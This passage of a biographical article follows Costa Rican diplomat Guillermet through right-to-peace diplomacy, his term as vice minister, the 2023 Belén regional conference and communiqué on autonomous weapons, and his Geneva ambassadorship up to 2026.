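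He gave a favourable account, saying that he had revived the UN's earlier idea of a culture of peace to preserve the work of the experts whose draft had failed. He considered this idea closely related to the right to peace. Campaigners who wanted the experts' articles restored would probably disagree that he had preserved their work.

He also traced the right to peace from Erasmus's *The Complaint of Peace* (1517) through Grotius, Kant and Victor Hugo. The book cites Erasmus's statement that the weary world demands peace and has a right to insist on it. That statement is a moral appeal to rulers, so it shows that the idea is old but has little bearing on whether the right exists in law.

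Guillermet asked governments to use "maximum effort and creativity" to agree on the title and Article 1. He wanted the Council's independent experts to consider peace within their subjects, and OHCHR to include the right in its daily work. He also suggested that national human rights institutions could adopt the same perspective.

Maya Brehm of Article 36, an organisation that works on weapons, spoke on the same panel. She said that in more than twenty years of disarmament work she had not often come across the term "right to peace".

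From the floor, the Spanish Society for International Human Rights Law repeated a request by 692 organisations to revise the declaration and add rights to disarmament and conscientious objection. According to OHCHR, Guillermet responded to the discussion by noting common elements that the declaration already reflected.

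## Vice minister for multilateral affairs, 2020 to 2023, and return to Geneva

Guillermet became vice minister in April 2020, after Foreign Minister Manuel Ventura and Vice Minister Lorena Aguilar had left the foreign ministry. Ventura left after about a year to move to the Organization of American States, a change the presidency attributed to wear and tear. Aguilar left to take a government position on climate change and gender policy. President Carlos Alvarado planned to name their successors within days, according to The Tico Times' *Manuel Ventura leaves Foreign Ministry to assume representation in the OAS*.

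Alvarado appears to have picked Guillermet, then deputy ambassador in New York, to replace Aguilar. The official biographies give the dates of his term but no reasons for the choice. He was well prepared, since he had been director general of foreign policy and had worked in both of Costa Rica's UN missions.

The office covers all kinds of international organisations, so part of Guillermet's job had little to do with human rights or peace. On 30 November 2021, for example, he met Doreen Bogdan-Martin, a director at the UN's telecommunications agency, and they discussed how digital technology could help with education and development, according to ITU (2021). ECLAC's biographies for its 39th session also list him as deputy minister. These brief notices give little information about the results of his work.

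### A new president and a seat on the Human Rights Council

Rodrigo Chaves succeeded Alvarado in May 2022. He accused the outgoing government of using embassies as "political spoils" and removed several diplomats it had appointed, according to El Financiero's *Rodrigo Chaves criticó el 'botín político' con las embajadas*. Guillermet kept his post under a new foreign minister, Arnoldo André. He had 24 years in the foreign service, so he was probably a less obvious target for a president complaining about political favours.

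Even so, senior jobs in the new government were not very secure. Observatorio de la Política Nacional's *Cambios en el gabinete* (2023), a University of Costa Rica list, records 34 changes among ministers, vice ministers and heads of public institutions by early July 2023, including 11 dismissals.

In October 2022 the General Assembly elected Costa Rica to the Human Rights Council for 2023 to 2025, with 134 of 192 possible votes. Costa Rica had sat on the Council once before, from 2012 to 2014. The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Given Seat on Human Rights Council* attributes the result to several years of diplomatic work. That work must have begun under Alvarado, and Guillermet was vice minister for at least part of it.

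He credited the victory to "perseverance and determination" and called human rights a historic pillar of the country's foreign policy. These were conventional remarks after an election and did not indicate what Costa Rica would do with the seat. He went on to serve as ambassador in Geneva for more than two years of the three-year term.

### Why Costa Rica called a conference on autonomous weapons

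His best-documented work as vice minister concerned autonomous weapons, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines as weapons that select targets and apply force without human intervention. Governments had been discussing them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts certain weapons, such as blinding lasers. They agreed on guiding principles in 2019 but on little of substance after that.

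The convention's members decide by consensus, so one government can stop a proposal that every other government supports. Guillermet would have recognised this problem from his work on the right to peace. According to Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, India, Russia and the United States had consistently resisted a binding treaty, and a handful of military powers, notably Russia, had blocked moves towards negotiations since 2021. Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham, who wrote the article, work for Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, so they are not neutral about who was to blame.

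Guillermet's search for consensus had failed in 2015. Costa Rica now took a different approach and invited the countries of its region to a meeting outside the convention, where Russia and the United States could observe but not block the result.

### His speech to the campaigners

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, held a conference in San José from 20 to 22 February 2023, just before the governments met. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* reports that 68 campaigners from 29 countries attended. Their main theme was "digital dehumanization", by which they meant reducing people to data points and using the data to make decisions that harm them. A weapon that selects human targets from sensor readings is an extreme example.

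The campaign invited Guillermet and representatives of several other states to the closing session. According to Human Rights Watch, he told the campaigners that his government strongly wanted a binding treaty and that "we cannot wait any longer."

*Stop Killer Robots Global Meeting Showcases Campaign's Strength* is a participant's account by Kantack, then a Harvard law student who had previously worked for Human Rights Watch. She appreciated Guillermet's discussion with campaign members about the region's commitment and some of the political difficulties ahead, but she doesn't say which difficulties he meant. The speech is good evidence of Costa Rica's position, but because the audience already agreed with him, it is little evidence of how he argued with governments that opposed a treaty.

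### The Belén conference and its communiqué

The regional conference followed on 23 and 24 February in Belén, near San José. It was the first regional meeting of governments on autonomous weapons. Thirteen countries from outside the region sent observers, including Russia, the United States, France, Germany and Japan. Kantack credits Costa Rica with allowing non-governmental organisations to make statements and sit on panels.

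Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, the ICRC's president, asked the governments for a strong regional commitment to a treaty. In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, Spoljaric Egger (2023) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those designed or used to target humans directly. All other autonomous weapons would face strict limits on their development and use.

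The Belén Communiqué, which the conference adopted on its second day, was less specific. The governments agreed to work together for "the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" with both prohibitions and regulations. They called it paramount to keep meaningful human control over force, so that individuals and states would remain accountable for what the weapons did. They also agreed to develop common positions, cooperate with civil society and academics, and continue discussing among themselves recommendations for the weapons convention and other forums, according to The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica Agrees on the Need to Regulate Autonomous Weapons*.

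The phrase "prohibitions and regulations" leaves open which weapons a treaty would ban. UNA-UK's *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023) took it to suggest that the governments wanted to outlaw some systems altogether, such as those that target people. This reading is plausible, but UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, was campaigning for such a ban. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) praised the communiqué for setting a clear common goal but acknowledged that it contained no specific roadmap. The communiqué also did not specify a forum for the negotiations.

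Most accounts, including The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation*, put the number of states supporting the communiqué at 33. Human Rights Watch says "more than 30". The figure of 33 is a little puzzling because Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) lists only 29 participating states from the region. Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 independent states, and the four missing from the list are Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They may have endorsed the text without attending, or some reports may have used the number of states in the region as the number of supporters.

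Nearly the whole region backed a treaty. The communiqué noted that several of its governments had already joined a wider UN statement on autonomous weapons the previous October. The conference added support from Caribbean states that did not belong to the weapons convention and so had no part in its decisions. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons represent urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023) also drew attention to these new supporters.

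### What Guillermet contributed

Costa Rica's government organised the conference with the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a local non-governmental organisation. Docherty (2023) thanked both at the start of her speech there, in *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*. Guillermet was apparently not the most senior Costa Rican involved, as Spoljaric Egger addressed her statement to the first vice president and the minister.

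Guillermet spoke to the campaigners. After the governments adopted the communiqué, he presented it with Maritza Chan, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN in New York. Just Security published a photograph of them presenting it. Future of Life Institute's *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023) also pictured them together, but gave him roughly the title he had held in the ministry until 2016. It is unclear who first proposed the conference, who drafted the communiqué and who persuaded the other governments. A vice minister for multilateral affairs would normally be involved in all three, but Guillermet's own involvement is only inferred from his job.

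The ICRC's president gave Guillermet the most direct credit two months later, at a conference in Luxembourg on 26 April. Spoljaric (2023), in *ICRC President calls for new, binding international constraints*, mentioned the communiqué and commended "Vice-Minister Guillermet-Fernández on Costa Rica's convening role". She was praising his country for bringing the governments together, and speakers at such events often thank a government through one of its officials. Still, she could have named the foreign minister or nobody at all, so the remark suggests that she regarded Guillermet as the official in charge.

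### The case against a new treaty

Governments that resisted a treaty could point out that international humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, already applied to autonomous weapons. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants whatever weapon they use. On this view, states need good practice in applying the existing rules. A week before the Belén conference, the United States proposed a political declaration of non-binding guidelines on the responsible military use of AI.

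The Netherlands issued a "call to action" the same day, at a conference it hosted with South Korea in The Hague, and later listed 57 countries as supporters. The call warned that adopting AI too early could cause inadvertent harm and that adopting it too slowly could put a country at a military disadvantage. A government whose rivals are building autonomous weapons has reason to take the second warning seriously.

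In Luxembourg, Spoljaric accepted that existing law already limits these weapons, but said new rules would bring clarity because states disagree about what those limits are. This is a good answer to the claim that current law is sufficient, because rules that each army interprets for itself offer civilians uncertain protection. It does less to address the fear of falling behind rivals, which a treaty can relieve only if those rivals join.

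Docherty and Wareham proposed leaving the consensus forum and negotiating among willing states, either independently or through the General Assembly. They cited the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and argued that like-minded governments can conclude strong agreements in 15 months or less. But India, Russia and the United States have not joined any of those three treaties.

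Guillermet and Fernández Puyana had made a similar objection to a UN declaration on peace that many states opposed. The comparison is imperfect because a treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, while a declaration's weight depends on broad support. A treaty can also make a weapon less respectable among countries that don't join. But rules on autonomous weapons would do much less to change warfare if the main military powers rejected them, and the Belén Communiqué did not offer a way to get those powers to join.

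### After Belén

Acheson (2023) reported in *Taking on the War-Builders* that the heavily armed states and some of their allies were still blocking binding rules at the next Geneva session, two weeks after the conference, though other governments had made new proposals.

The communiqué had more effect within the region. ICRC's *Regulating autonomous weapons* lists three further texts from the Americas in 2023: a resolution of the Organization of American States, a communiqué of the Central American Integration System and a resolution of the Central American Parliament. In September, Caribbean governments met in Trinidad and Tobago and adopted a declaration that addressed much of what the Belén communiqué had left open. The governments called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or uncontrollable and on those meant for use against people, with regulations for the rest, according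 to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023). The ICRC's president had made a similar request in Costa Rica.

As of late 2026, there is still no treaty. States held informal consultations at the UN in May 2025, where Chan spoke as chair of the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The consultations covered legal, humanitarian, security and ethical questions, but they were not the negotiations that the region had called urgent two years earlier.

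### Ambassador in Geneva, 2023 to 2026

Guillermet transferred from the vice ministry to the Geneva mission on 21 June 2023, according to the Observatorio de la Política Nacional. He presented his credentials in September to Tatiana Valovaya, the head of the UN's Geneva office, according to UN Geneva. He had been the mission's deputy until he left it eight years earlier.

Little public information is available about his work as ambassador. International Gender Champions, a network of senior officials, lists his pledges to support gender balance on panels, oppose gender-based violence and take part in at least four events a year on gender issues. He headed the mission for most of Costa Rica's term on the Human Rights Council, where the ambassador usually leads a country's delegation. No statement of his on autonomous weapons or AI from these years is readily available, even though the weapons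 convention meets in Geneva. Other members of the mission may have handled the subject.

Laura Fernández became president in May 2026 and announced at the end of that month that Mario Zamora Cordero would replace Guillermet in Geneva. Zamora, a lawyer, had been minister of public security from 2011 to 2014 and again from 2023. He presented his credentials in August, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Costa Rica Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2026).

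Both men had started at the Ombudsman's Office in 1993, but Zamora kept his permanent position there through long periods of leave. He gave it up only in June 2026, when the office refused him four more years of unpaid leave for the Geneva posting (Villalobos, 2026, *Tras 15 años de permisos, Mario Zamora renuncia a plaza*).

Zamora is a political appointee, so a career diplomat no longer holds the post. Fernández told reporters in June that she would choose people from outside the career service only as an exception. By 12 August, nine of her 15 diplomatic appointments had gone to such people, according to *Donantes, exdiputados y colaboradores del gobierno son ahora nuevos embajadores* (Mora, 2026). Nothing in the coverage suggests that she was dissatisfied with Guillermet, who had been in Geneva for almost three years.

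His current post is unknown. He is not among the 15 appointees Mora counted or the ambassadors listed in La Nación's October 2026 article *Estos son los siete nuevos embajadores de Costa Rica*.
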